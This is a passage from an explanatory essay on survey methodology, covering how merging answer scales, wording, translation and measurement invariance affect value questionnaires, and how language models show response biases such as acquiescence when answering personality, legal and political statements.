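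Merging also weakens correlations. Let X be an opinion and Y something related to it, both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let their correlation be ρ. Now replace X with D, which is +1 for people above the median and −1 for people below it. D has a variance of 1, and its covariance with X is the average distance of X from zero, which for a normal distribution is √(2/π). Since Y is related to D only through X,

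correlation of D and Y = ρ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.80ρ

If Y is split at its median as well, the correlation becomes

(2/π) × arcsin ρ ≈ 0.64ρ when ρ is small

A true correlation of 0.30 would then appear as about 0.19. The researcher would need about two and a half times as many people to detect it, because the required sample grows roughly with the inverse square of the correlation. Stronger correlations shrink proportionally a little less, so a correlation of 0.50 would appear as 0.33.

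Few polar statements divide people in half, and uneven splits weaken correlations more. If 90% of people fall on one side, splitting one variable multiplies its correlations by 0.58 instead of 0.80. Different splits can also limit how strongly two merged answers correlate. If 90% choose "I agree" on one question and 50% do so on another, their correlation can't exceed 0.33, even if everyone who agrees with the less popular statement also agrees with the more popular one. A benchmark could therefore make two closely linked values look almost independent because one is more widely shared.

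Keeping four steps avoids most of this. If four statements each covered a quarter of a normally distributed opinion and the researcher scored them from 1 to 4, the factor would be about 0.93. The refined version of IndieValueCatalog uses nearly this arrangement for its long scales, although real answers seldom divide so evenly.

Merging answers on the same side of a scale can still be reasonable, because some people use the ends of a scale freely while others avoid them, and keeping only the side removes that difference. Merged answers are also easier to predict. GPT-4o chose the right refined statement 36% of the time and the right polar statement 63% of the time, though part of that gain comes from having fewer statements to choose from. But merged answers don't show how strongly people hold a value.

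### How people read "quite" and "very"

Finer statements preserve more only if people understand their words in roughly the same way, and British and American readers often understand "quite" differently. In British English, "quite good" often means only fairly good, while Americans tend to use it to mean something closer to very good. In Q131, respondents from either country can tell how strong "quite secure" is because it sits between "very secure" and "not very secure". A reader who sees only "I feel quite secure these days" has to interpret "quite" the way they usually would.

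Many respondents have misunderstood even plainer words. Kalton and Schuman describe British interviews in which people explained how they had understood questions about television. One question asked what proportion of their evening viewing they spent on news programmes. Very few of the 246 people knew what "proportion" meant, and only one knew how to work it out. In another question, many took "weekday" to mean any day of the week, or any day but Sunday. They could all still have answered, and the recorded data would not have shown the mistake.

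The labels at the ends of a scale can also mean different things in different countries. When Züll and Scholz asked what people understood by "right" in politics, 16% of Germans mentioned national socialism, while 8% of Americans mentioned freedom. A statement such as "I am on the right politically" could therefore be translated well and still be much harder for Germans to accept than for Americans.

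### The changes that a conversion makes

A benchmark builder can turn a question into a set of statements and keep most of the original words. The main change is in what the reader sees alongside those words, since a statement shown without its alternatives gives only one side.

Rewriting survey questions as statements usually removes the "don't know" option, since few builders write a statement for it, and some formats also drop the middle position. Ranking questions still measure a trade-off only if the statements contain "most important" or force a choice. Even the refined statements leave out some steps of long scales.

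Converting a question into a statement doesn't require a change like the one from "allow" to "forbid", but a writer can easily introduce one when wording the negative answer. A no to "Should the government allow this?" could become "The government should not allow this" or "The government should forbid this". Both look like faithful conversions, but in 1940 the choice between those verbs changed the result by 21 percentage points.

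## What does survey translation show about keeping questions equivalent?

A translator changes every word of a questionnaire while trying to measure the same thing. Survey organisations have done this for decades, using written procedures and statistical checks, so their experience is a good guide to what careful rewriting can achieve. Translation is easier than most of the conversions described so far, because a translated question is still a question and keeps its answer options.

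### How a team translates a questionnaire

The European Social Survey writes its questionnaire in British English. Each national team translates it into every language that at least 5% of its country's population speak as a first language. According to the survey, the teams follow a procedure called TRAPD (translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation). They also get a checklist and detailed instructions, such as Dorer's *ESS Round 11 Translation Guidelines* (2022).

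In *The TRAPD method for survey translation*, the European Values Study describes how it translated its 2017 questionnaire. Two or more translators each wrote a draft independently. They then met with a reviewer, compared the drafts and agreed on a version. An adjudicator, who was often the reviewer, checked that version against the master questionnaire and approved it for pretest or fieldwork.

The independent drafts reveal choices that a single translator might make without noticing. If one German translator describes secure surroundings as *sicher* (safe, secure or certain) and another as *geschützt* (protected), the team has to decide what the English meant. Notes from the questionnaire's designers can help. In the notes on Schwartz's portraits that GESIS documents, "care for" means to look after someone, and "seeks" in "He seeks every chance he can to have fun" means active pursuit,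 not just taking the chances that come along.

Translation can also improve the original questions. In the 1990s, the survey researcher Janet Harkness developed *advance translation*, in which experienced translators and survey researchers translate a draft of the questionnaire. The aim is to find problems while the designers can still fix the source text (Dorer, 2011). Translators make good proofreaders because they have to decide what each phrase means before they can translate it.

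In *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*, Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025) describe using these methods to revise Schwartz's portraits for people who fill in the questionnaire themselves. To refine the final wording, they drew on problems found in translation and on interviews in several languages about how people from different migration backgrounds understood the portraits.

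This procedure could also be used within a single language. Two people could independently turn World Values Survey questions into statements, and a reviewer could compare their sentences. The comparison would probably reveal ambiguous sentences such as "I attend religious services less often".

### Why translating back is not enough

A cheaper check is *back-translation*. One person translates the questionnaire, another translates the result back into the original language, and someone compares that version with the original. Behr and Hanke (2019) trace the method to Richard Brislin's 1970 work and call it problematic, especially as the only check. The Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines on translation, by Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016), recommend translation by a team instead and state that back-translation is inconsistent with current research.

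Back-translation lets a researcher check a translation without knowing the language. But the researcher is judging the back-translation, which no respondent will read. If the German version of "secure surroundings" comes back as "safe surroundings", the researcher may suspect a mistake, even though the German is fine and the back-translator just preferred another English word. If "How secure do you feel?" comes back unchanged, the researcher approves it, but the German wording might also suggest feeling sure of oneself, which the researcher can't see from the English.

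*Assessing the use of back translation* (Behr, 2017) examined the records of the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey. When additional people repeated the comparison between the original and the back-translation, they were inconsistent about which passages looked wrong. Behr also had native speakers check the translations directly. Back-translation had revealed some real problems, but it had also raised quite a few false alarms and missed many other problems.

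A similar check on rewritten questionnaires would have the same weakness. Given the list of answer options, anyone could convert the sentence about attending services "less often" back into the right answer to Question 171, so the sentence would pass despite its ambiguity. Recovering the original shows that the information is still there, but not that respondents will understand the new version the same way.

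### Configural, metric and scalar invariance

Even a good translation may not work like the original, so researchers also compare the answers. They usually model each item with an equation like this one:

answer = intercept + loading × construct + error

The *construct* is the person's position on the value. The *loading* is how much the answer rises when the construct rises by one point, and the *intercept* is the predicted answer when the construct is zero. Researchers estimate the equation separately for each country or language and test how much of it is the same across them. Each of the usual levels of measurement invariance, also called equivalence, adds a requirement to the one before it.

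| Level | What has to be the same in every group | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items go with which construct | The general structure of the values |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How the value relates to other things, such as age or voting |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average scores |

Take the portrait about fun, with invented numbers on a scale where 6 means "very much like me". In country A, the translator keeps the active sense of "seeks". In country B, the portrait describes someone who takes every chance to have fun, and more people recognise themselves in it. The loading is 0.8 in both countries, but the intercept is 0.4 in A and 1.0 in B. If people in both countries value pleasure equally, with an average of 4 on the construct, the average answers will be

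country A: 0.4 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.6

country B: 1.0 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2

One verb accounts for the whole 0.6 difference that makes Country B appear to care more about pleasure. Averaging this portrait with a second, well-translated one would halve the false difference. The shift can also hide a real difference. If people in A averaged 4.75 on the construct, their average answer would also be 4.2, and the two countries would look the same.

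Comparisons within each country would still be valid. If young people are one point higher than old people on the construct, their answers will be 0.8 higher in both countries. If the loading in B were only 0.4, the same gap between generations would look half as wide there.

To test invariance, researchers force more and more of the equation to be the same across groups and check how much worse the model fits the data. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), where values close to 1 indicate a good fit. A drop of more than 0.01, together with a worsening on a second measure, counts as evidence against the added restriction. When full invariance fails, many researchers settle for partial invariance, which requires at least two items per construct to work the same way across groups. Sokolov, who has worked on the World Values Survey, notes that a few studies have cast doubt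 on whether this is enough.

These tests detect items that have shifted relative to one another. They can therefore miss a format effect that shifts all the items for a value together, such as acquiescence when every item is forward-keyed.

### Schwartz's portraits in four languages

*How Harmful are Survey Translations?* (Davidov and De Beuckelaer, 2010) tested how well translation preserved Schwartz's 21 portraits. It used two rounds of the European Social Survey, from 2004–2005 and 2006–2007, with about 17,000 people in each. The researchers chose ten countries or parts of countries that shared four languages between them. For example, they could compare Germany with Austria, where people had answered in the same language, and with France, where people had answered in a different one.

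Researchers had to merge neighbouring values such as conformity and tradition, which were too closely related to separate. Across all ten groups at once, the portraits reached configural and partial metric invariance. In the earlier round, the CFI barely dropped between the configural model (0.903) and the partial metric model (0.900), but it fell to 0.853 with partial scalar invariance. So researchers could compare across these countries how values relate to other things, but not how strongly people hold them.

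Since ten groups are harder to match than two, Davidov and De Beuckelaer also tested pairs of groups. They drew 30 random pairs with different languages and compared them with 16 pairs that shared a language.

| Values that failed partial scalar invariance | Different languages (30 pairs) | Same language (16 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 73% | 50% |
| At least two | 33% | 13% |
| At least three | 20% | 0% |

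We would expect this pattern if translation does some harm. But there were few pairs, and the same countries appear in several of them, so the gap between 73% and 50% could be due to chance. Countries that share a language also tend to share other things, and Davidov and De Beuckelaer acknowledge that they couldn't separate the effect of language from that of the rest of culture.

At least one value failed in 50% of the pairs that shared a language, which is at least as informative as the gap. Great Britain and Ireland passed for every value in both rounds, as did the Netherlands and Dutch-speaking Belgium, so all eight failures came from the 12 comparisons among French- or German-speaking groups. A failed test therefore doesn't prove that the translation was bad. People can read the same sentence differently, and national teams may not have worded their versions identically.

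Hedonism, the value measured by the portrait about fun, failed most often among the pairs with different languages. This may be partly because it has only two portraits, and both have to work the same way to meet even the partial standard. A merged value such as conformity-tradition has four and can still meet the standard if one works differently. Shortening a questionnaire while rewriting it therefore makes equivalence harder to demonstrate.

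The European Social Survey's translators had a written procedure and a questionnaire designed for use across cultures. Anyone who converts questions into statements with fewer checks has little reason to expect averages that are more comparable than the survey's.

### The dispute over emancipative values

Some researchers don't accept that a failed invariance test rules out comparing averages. The longest argument about this concerns *emancipative values*, an index that the political scientist Christian Welzel built from the World Values Survey to measure how much people favour freedom of choice and equal opportunities. Researchers have used the index to explain why some countries become democratic.

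The index averages 12 items, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, in four groups of three. "Autonomy" uses the list of qualities children should learn, and "voice" uses the postmaterialist goals of free speech and more say in decisions. "Equality" covers women's access to jobs, education and political leadership. "Choice" covers how justifiable respondents find homosexuality, abortion and divorce.

In his 2015 talk *Index of Emancipative Values*, Sokolov asked his audience to imagine two people. One fully supports women's equality but gives no priority to free speech or a say in government, and the other is the reverse. If both score 1 on autonomy and choice, both average 0.75. Someone with moderate to high scores on all four components, such as 0.50, 0.66, 0.77 and 0.83, averages only 0.69. The average ranks these people, but it's unclear what those ranked higher have more of.

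Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, then tested whether the 12 items belong together in the same way across Welzel's ten cultural zones. Even configural invariance failed. He had to drop the item on men's right to jobs in three zones and the one on free speech in five to get estimates from the model. Every zone had at least one item with a loading below 0.30, and some loadings were negative.

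Part of this failure could come from the answer formats. As Sokolov points out, autonomy and voice rely on choices from a list, which don't suit ordinary factor analysis, the method behind these tests. But he also cites a study by Ippel, Gelissen and Moors that used a method designed for rankings and still found that the postmaterialist items weren't invariant across ten Western European countries. The equality items, which are ordinary agree/disagree statements, failed as well.

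The three choice items did much better, although they failed the strict test. The CFI fell from 1.000 to 0.911 when the loadings had to be equal, and to 0.557 when the intercepts did too. Sokolov then used a newer method that allows small differences between groups. The choice items were approximately invariant across the zones when 95% of the differences were expected to lie within about 0.2 in either direction, although one way of setting the scale needed a looser limit.

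Several mainly Muslim countries still stood out because people's views on homosexuality were less closely related to their views on abortion and divorce than elsewhere. Sokolov suggests that religion is the reason, since Islamic law treats homosexual acts as a crime but allows abortion and divorce in some circumstances. If he is right, the items work differently because people's values are organised differently, and rewording the items would not, and should not, remove that difference.

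Welzel and Ronald Inglehart, who long led the World Values Survey, had already answered an earlier finding of this kind in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016). They argued that researchers should judge an index by its links with things outside the questionnaire rather than by how closely its items correlate. The index combines items because they complement each other in theory, much as an index of human development combines income, education and life expectancy, which nobody expects to rise and fall together in every country. On this view, low correlations among the items don't matter if national averages predict what the theory says they should, such as democracy.

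Welzel and colleagues later added a mathematical argument, restated in *Against the Mainstream*, that non-invariance is an artefact of comparing groups with very different averages on scales that have fixed ends. On a scale from 1 to 10, the variance of the answers can be as high as 20.25 if the average is 5.5. If the average is 1.5, the variance can't exceed 4.25, because nearly everyone is at or close to 1. When people hardly differ on an item, their answers to it can't explain much of how they differ on other items. A country where almost everyone condemns homosexuality might therefore fail the invariance test because opinion is so one-sided, even if people there understand the question the same way as people elsewhere.

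This is a good reason not to treat every failure as a misunderstanding. It could explain some of what Sokolov found in Muslim countries, but not everything. The scale has the same ends in Great Britain and France, for instance, and it's hard to see how they would explain the effect of a mistranslated verb. Fixed ends also don't make a shifted intercept harmless.

In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022), Meuleman and colleagues object to the proposed alternative. They argue that a link between the index and democracy is evidence for the index only if its scores are already comparable, so the link can't establish comparability. They also give two examples in which ignoring non-invariance substantially distorts the conclusions.

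For example, agreement counts against equality on all three equality items, so acquiescence makes people look less egalitarian. If acquiescence is more common in less democratic countries, equality scores will correlate with democracy even if people's views on women are the same everywhere. Under Welzel and Inglehart's test, that correlation would count in the index's favour.

An index can also predict an outcome well when its components affect that outcome in opposite directions. Sokolov simulated 30,000 people with two separate values, one of which raised an outcome (with a coefficient of 0.68) while the other lowered it (−0.25). A single index that combined the two still predicted the outcome, with a coefficient of 0.40. Anyone who judged the index by that result would have accepted it without noticing that one of the values lowered the outcome.

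Welzel and colleagues are right that exact equality is a very demanding standard, and Sokolov's own results for the choice items suggest that approximate equality is a better one. Falling short of exact equality can also do limited practical harm. In three of the four waves Sokolov compared, countries' simple averages on choice correlated at 0.91 to 0.94 with averages that allowed for small differences in how the items worked, and in the other wave the correlation was 0.82. But the case for replacing invariance tests with external links is weak, especially for rewritten questionnaires. The original and a rewritten version could both predict religious attendance and still give different averages, or measure different things that are each related to religion.

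### Political statements in English, Spanish and French

The same problems arise when the respondent is a language model. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the Political Compass, an online test with 62 agree/disagree statements. Eighteen statements measure economic left-right views, and 43 measure libertarian-authoritarian views. The models answered each statement separately, four times, in the official English, Spanish and French versions.

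All five models scored on the economic left in every language, but how far left varied. OpenAI's older model GPT-3.5 scored −5.65 in English, −3.53 in Spanish and −0.87 in French (lower numbers are further left). Qwen-2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the same score in English and Spanish.

To find out whether the official translations were responsible, the researchers used the translation program DeepL to make new Spanish and French versions from the English. They also reworded the statements within each language by using DeepL to translate them into German and back. The table shows the differences in GPT-3.5's economic scores between pairs of languages. A positive number means the score was further right in the first language.

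| Version | Spanish minus English | French minus English | Spanish minus French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 2.125 | 4.781 | −2.656 |
| New translation | 2.656 | 5.625 | −2.969 |
| Paraphrase | −0.031 | 2.594 | −2.625 |

Across all models, 13 differences had been robust to the choice of statements. With the new translations, 12 of them kept their direction and remained robust. But paraphrasing eliminated GPT-3.5's difference between Spanish and English.

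The last column helps explain why. The difference between Spanish and French stayed almost the same, while the differences between each of them and English fell by about 2.2 points. The simplest explanation is that the paraphrase moved the English score, which changed every comparison with English. The English economic scores of four of the five models did move to the right, by 0.9 to 2.5 points. A researcher with only the official questionnaires would have attributed to the Spanish language an effect that depended on the wording of the English statements.

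This was hard to see in the answers to individual statements. Across models and languages, average answers to the official and paraphrased statements correlated at 0.79 to 0.97, which many researchers would accept as evidence that the versions are interchangeable. But a shift shared by all the answers doesn't affect the correlation. If a model's answers to four statements average 0, 1, 1 and 2 in one version and 1, 2, 2 and 3 in the other, the correlation is perfect even though every average is one step closer to agreement. Smaller shifts also add up, because the economic score is based on the sum over 18 statements.

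The original difference of 2.125 was not very precise, though. When the researchers repeatedly drew new sets from the 18 economic statements, 95% of the results lay between 0.22 and 4.47. A machine also wrote the paraphrases, and some may have changed a statement's meaning, which would justify a different answer. But the problem appeared both in an old model with erratic answers and in GPT-5.2, the newest OpenAI model tested, which had correlations of at least 0.95 between the official and paraphrased versions. GPT-5.2's economic scores in Spanish and English were almost the same with the official wording, but the Spanish score was a full point further left with the paraphrases.

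Levy Yeyati and colleagues treat a model's political score as the result of the model, the language, the wording and the test together. They don't conclude that a model has different politics in different languages. When they used another political test, the differences between languages changed in size for most models, and some changed direction.

Comparisons between models were also unreliable. Four or five of the ten possible pairs of models changed order when the language changed from English to Spanish or French. Some of these reversals mean little, since two models were only 0.06 points apart on the social scale in English. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, found more stability with dilemmas that have two defensible options. They tested 20 models, 11 of them also in Russian. The models kept broadly the same order across languages, topics and assigned roles, even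 though scores could shift by more than a fifth of the scale.

In another 2026 study, Weeber and colleagues found that models' responses to 239 statements from voting advice tools showed very few differences across five Western European languages. But as Levy Yeyati and colleagues report, the study included only the six of 15 models that passed checks for robust answers. Those checks may well have excluded the models whose answers depended most on the wording.

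## Do language models respond to statements as people do?

If rewording a question moved language models in the same direction as people, researchers could reuse the corrections that survey methodologists have developed for people. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested this with nine models, including several sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They took opinion questions from the Pew Research Center and changed them in five ways that are known to affect people:

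- They turned a choice between two options into a yes/no question, usually one that began with a phrase like "Wouldn't you agree".
- They replaced "allow" or a similar word with "forbid".
- They reversed the order of the answer options.
- They added or removed a middle option.
- They added "don't know".

They also introduced typing errors and scrambled letters, which people generally read past. Each model answered every version 50 times.

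No model shifted in the human direction on all five changes. The largest basic Llama 2 model came closest, with four out of five, but its answers to the "forbid" questions moved 42 percentage points in the opposite direction. All nine models also gave significantly different answers after at least some of the spelling changes. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, the "Wouldn't you agree" wording raised the share choosing the first option by about 6 points, while typing errors lowered it by about 12.

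The results for acquiescence alone were closer to the human pattern. Six of the nine models answered yes more often than they had chosen the matching option, two showed no significant change and one shifted in the opposite direction. However, the rewriting was imprecise. One question about whether advertisers may use facial recognition to see how people react to displays became a question about whether companies should be forbidden to use it to track their employees' attendance. A person could easily accept the first use and want to ban the second. Tjuatja and colleagues also didn't give the rewritten questions to people, so they could compare only the direction of each shift with earlier research, not its size.

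### Do models prefer to say "no"?

"Wouldn't you agree" is ambiguous even to people, and Braun (2025) wanted a cleaner test. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, he gave five models nine tasks in English, German and Polish, with five phrasings of each question. The neutral phrasing offered two options, such as whether a contract clause was valid or void. Three others asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was, and whether the model disagreed. The fifth used the wording "don't you agree". The tasks all used legal documents and had right answers, and none of the questions was about values.

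In English, changing the neutral question to a simple yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. The table gives the shares of 3,394 English answers, calculated from Braun's counts.

| Model | Second option, neutral question | "No" to "Is it valid?" | "No" to "Do you agree?" | "No" to "Do you disagree?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 41% | 33% | 41% |
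| Mistral Small 24B | 20% | 62% | 58% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12% | 29% | 25% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48% | 63% | 62% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 63% | 58% | 43% |

Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" whether it means disagreement or agreement. His evidence for the agreement case is in the last column, where the models were asked if they disagreed with the statement, so answering "no" meant accepting it. Four of the five models gave this answer more often than they had chosen the second option in the neutral question.

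But that comparison uses the wrong baseline, because "no" to the disagree question corresponds to the *first* option. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option 86% of the time, so to be consistent it should have answered "no" 86% of the time, but it did so 41% of the time. All five models gave fewer "no" answers to the disagree question than their neutral choices implied.

The agree and disagree questions can also serve as a forward-keyed and reverse-keyed pair. If a model were consistent, its shares of "no" to the two questions would add up to 100%. They add up to 102% for GPT-4o but only 70% to 80% for the other four models, which said *yes* too often. This gap of 20 to 30 points is larger than the 10 points Krosnick considers typical for people. Confusion may explain some of the gap, since "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" is an awkward question. The experiment shows that phrasing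 has a large effect on these models, but it doesn't establish a general preference for "no".

The shift wasn't always harmful either. For Mistral, the simple yes/no question nearly tripled the number of correct "no" answers and raised the number of wrong "no" answers by about half. With a value question, nobody could tell whether such a shift was an improvement. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish, although phrasing also affected the answers in those languages.

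Experiments with other material suggest that some models lean towards "yes" and others towards "no". Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models yes/no questions about logic, such as whether someone who will probably be at a party might be there. They compared each model's accuracy when "yes" was correct with its accuracy when "no" was correct. Fifteen models leaned towards "yes" and 14 towards "no". Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned slightly towards "yes", while its Claude Opus 4.7 leaned more clearly towards "no". The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the results describe quick answers.

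In the same experiment, small differences in negation had a large effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 79% of the time when questions began "Is it incorrect that", but 18% of the time when they began "Is it not correct that". With the second wording, its share of "yes" answers rose from 24% to 85%. That wording often invites agreement in ordinary English, so the model may have read it as many people would. Researchers who reverse value statements for a language model should therefore be careful where they put the "not".

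Moral dilemmas resemble value questionnaires more than contract clauses or logic puzzles do. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared models with 490 people and found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", a bias the people didn't show. Rephrasing the question could change a model's decision even when the physical action stayed the same.

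### Forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items in 56 models

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) ran the largest test comparing response bias with content, in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They treated each of 56 models as a respondent and gave them 29 instruments, by which they mean scales or tasks that each measure one trait. Forty-six of the models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, and ten were proprietary.

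Five of the instruments came from a 300-item personality questionnaire that 20,993 people had also answered. Its items are split almost evenly between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. The other 24 instruments, which 1,507 people had answered, measured willingness to take risks through questionnaires and tasks such as choosing between lotteries. In the main experiment, each model got one item per conversation, worded as it had been for people.

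Meyer and colleagues used the same formula for separating trait from bias that survey researchers use for balanced questionnaires, and added a test that applies to a whole group of respondents. If F and R are again a respondent's average answers to the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, and trait and bias are unrelated,

covariance of F and R = variance of bias − variance of trait

So a negative correlation between F and R means that respondents differ more in the trait, and a positive one means that they differ more in bias. With enough items for random error to average out, the correlation r also gives the share of the differences that is due to bias:

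share due to bias = (1 + r) / 2

The correlations had opposite signs in models and people for all five personality traits.

| Trait | 56 models | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

For neuroticism, the formula gives bias a share of (1 + 0.68) / 2 = 84% of the variation between models and (1 − 0.82) / 2 = 9% of the variation between people. Models that agreed more strongly that they worry also tended to agree more strongly that they keep their cool. Across the five traits, bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation for models and 9% to 16% for people.

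Five models gave the same number for every item, which would produce a positive correlation by itself. Without those models, the correlations were still between +0.55 and +0.74.

The models were also biased in opposite directions, with some agreeing too much and others too little, so this was not acquiescence in the usual sense. It doesn't look much like flattery of the user either, since that would probably push most models the same way.

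### Why reliability depends on the keying

This kind of bias can make a questionnaire look reliable. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers to different items correlated at 0.61 on average, and Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was close to zero, and alpha fell as low as −0.52 on one task.

Suppose ten statements are all forward-keyed and a group of models differs only in how readily they agree, not in the trait. If the resulting correlation between items is 0.61, alpha is 0.94. If researchers reverse two of the statements and flip the answers to them, those two items correlate at −0.61 with the other eight, and alpha drops to 0.68. With three reversed items it is 0.30, and with five it is below zero. The models agree as consistently as before, but their agreement now counts for the trait on some items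 and against it on others.

Across the 29 instruments, the proportion of reverse-keyed items and the average correlation between items were correlated at −0.95 in models and −0.41 in people. Human answers also became somewhat less consistent as the keying became more balanced, perhaps because reversed items are harder to answer or because scales with no reversed items overstate human consistency too.

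Reverse-keyed items often contain a negation, and language models handle negation badly, so Meyer and colleagues checked whether negation was the cause. They recalculated the personality correlations using only reverse-keyed items without a negation, and no correlation changed by more than 0.08. They also point out that an impulsivity questionnaire in their set has an explicit negation in only one of its 30 items.

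Model size didn't explain the pattern either. The open-weight models ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger ones were slightly less biased, but the correlation was weak and not significant for any trait. The link between keying and apparent reliability was almost the same in the smaller and larger halves of the group. It also persisted when models could see earlier items, and when the researchers reversed the order of the options or used the probabilities the models assigned to each option instead of their written answers.

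The choice of items could change a model's apparent personality. When Meyer and colleagues scored forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items separately, the average person had nearly the same profile on both, while many models had clearly different profiles. The differences were larger for risk-taking than for personality.

### How much the bias share can tell us

Bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the differences between models, which doesn't mean that it determines 81% to 90% of a model's answers. Companies train chatbots for similar work and may well have made them alike in many ways. If models differ little in a trait, even a modest bias will account for most of the differences between them.

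The same amount of bias accounts for more of the variance in scores among models than among people if models' traits vary less. As an invented example, suppose bias has a standard deviation of 0.2 scale points in both groups, while traits have a standard deviation of 0.5 among people and 0.08 among models. Bias then accounts for 14% of the variance among people and 86% among models.

The bias was also larger in many models than in people. Meyer and colleagues put its average size at 0.48 for open-weight models, 0.23 for proprietary ones and 0.09 for the average person. But averaging over thousands of people cancels much of their individual bias. The proprietary models did better when compared with individuals on the personality questionnaire. Their typical bias matched the human median for agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice as large for openness and extraversion.

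The ten proprietary models included Claude Opus and GPT-5.4, but ten are too few for firm conclusions about the most capable systems. The 56 models in the full group also aren't independent respondents, because some are different sizes of the same model. Each model answered in its default state, and Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what should count as one "individual". One chatbot's answers may differ more when it plays two characters than the answers of two chatbots in their default states.

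Some of this bias may also depend on content. A model trained not to claim that it has feelings, for example, might reject both "I often feel anxious" and "I usually feel calm". The formula would count this as a strong tendency to disagree, even though the model was rejecting both statements because they attribute feelings to it. This couldn't explain a preference for one label in a choice between lotteries, but it might explain some of the personality results.

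Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) found evidence that models differ in this way. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, they gave 50 models 45 questionnaires, including some on values, and found that a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation in the models' scores. Models at one end were more likely to agree with statements about inner experience and less likely to give socially desirable answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro were far apart on this dimension, so models from the same company don't necessarily answer alike.

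To test this interpretation, Plisiecki and colleagues also asked the models to answer as a typical human. They scored each model on the items where this instruction reduced disagreement between models, and the scores correlated at 0.86 with the shared dimension. That fits the idea that models differ in what they will say about themselves. But six properties of the items, including inner experience and social desirability, together explained only 22% of the variation in how strongly items were linked to the dimension.

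Q131 asks how secure people feel, so a model that denies having feelings could reject all four value statements, from "I feel very secure these days" to the one about not feeling secure at all. A researcher would learn only that the model doesn't describe itself as having feelings.

### Models that answer for particular people

Models may behave differently when they have a person to imitate. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 recent models the profiles of 100 real Lithuanian employees, including age, education and job, and had the models complete workplace questionnaires as those people. Two questionnaires had both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, so the researchers could measure acquiescence separately from content.

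The models agreed slightly more than the people did, by an average of 0.24 human standard deviations. The shift was towards agreement in 29 models, and across all models it ranged from −0.54 in Claude Sonnet 5 to +1.26 in Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Models differed more from people in how they used the scale. They chose the middle option too often and the ends too rarely, although the instructions told them to use the full range. The standard deviation of one respondent's answers across items was 0.79 points in the simulations and 1.19 among the real employees.

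Forward-keyed and reverse-keyed answers correlated negatively in all 31 models that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė retested. This is compatible with the positive correlations across the 56 models, because Meyer and colleagues compared models with each other, whereas Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared simulated employees within each model. If a model agrees too readily by the same amount for every employee, that bias can't affect the correlation. A negative correlation within a model is therefore a good sign that the model distinguishes statements from their opposites, but it doesn't rule out a constant bias.

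A follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), added newer models and found that the bias can also depend on how researchers collect the answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna leaned towards agreement by 0.53 human standard deviations when it wrote its answers as text, and by 1.48 when an interface returned a probability for each option. The prompts also differed in language and layout, and the researchers couldn't verify that both services ran exactly the same model. Still, using acquiescence measured through one interface to correct answers from the other could produce large errors.

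### What this means for value questionnaires

Most of these experiments used personality, risk, workplace or legal questions, so their figures don't carry over directly to values. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) describes a 2025 study that varied the questions and answers of the World Values Survey and found that models were very sensitive to the changes, in ways that mirrored human response biases. But the 2023 experiment with Pew questions found no consistent human-like pattern. The newer models, the different questions or the choice of changes could each account for the difference.

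The keying problem can affect Schwartz's portraits because they describe only people who hold a value. If models differ in how readily they say "like me", a high Cronbach's alpha across models would be weak evidence that the two security portraits measure security.

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) presents the portraits with the answer options in both orders, from "very much like me" down and from "not like me at all" up. Averaging the two versions can cancel a preference for whichever option comes first, but not a preference for the words "like me", which mean the same thing in both orders. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the scale for only half of the items, but they haven't tested whether that would separate bias from the trait being measured.

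Subtracting a respondent's average over all 21 portraits, as GESIS recommends, removes some of the bias, but only if the bias is about the same for every portrait. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was more stable within a single questionnaire than between questionnaires and tasks, so a correction estimated from the same portraits is more likely to work than one from another questionnaire or task. A researcher who rewrites the portraits as agree/disagree statements would have to estimate the bias again in the new format.

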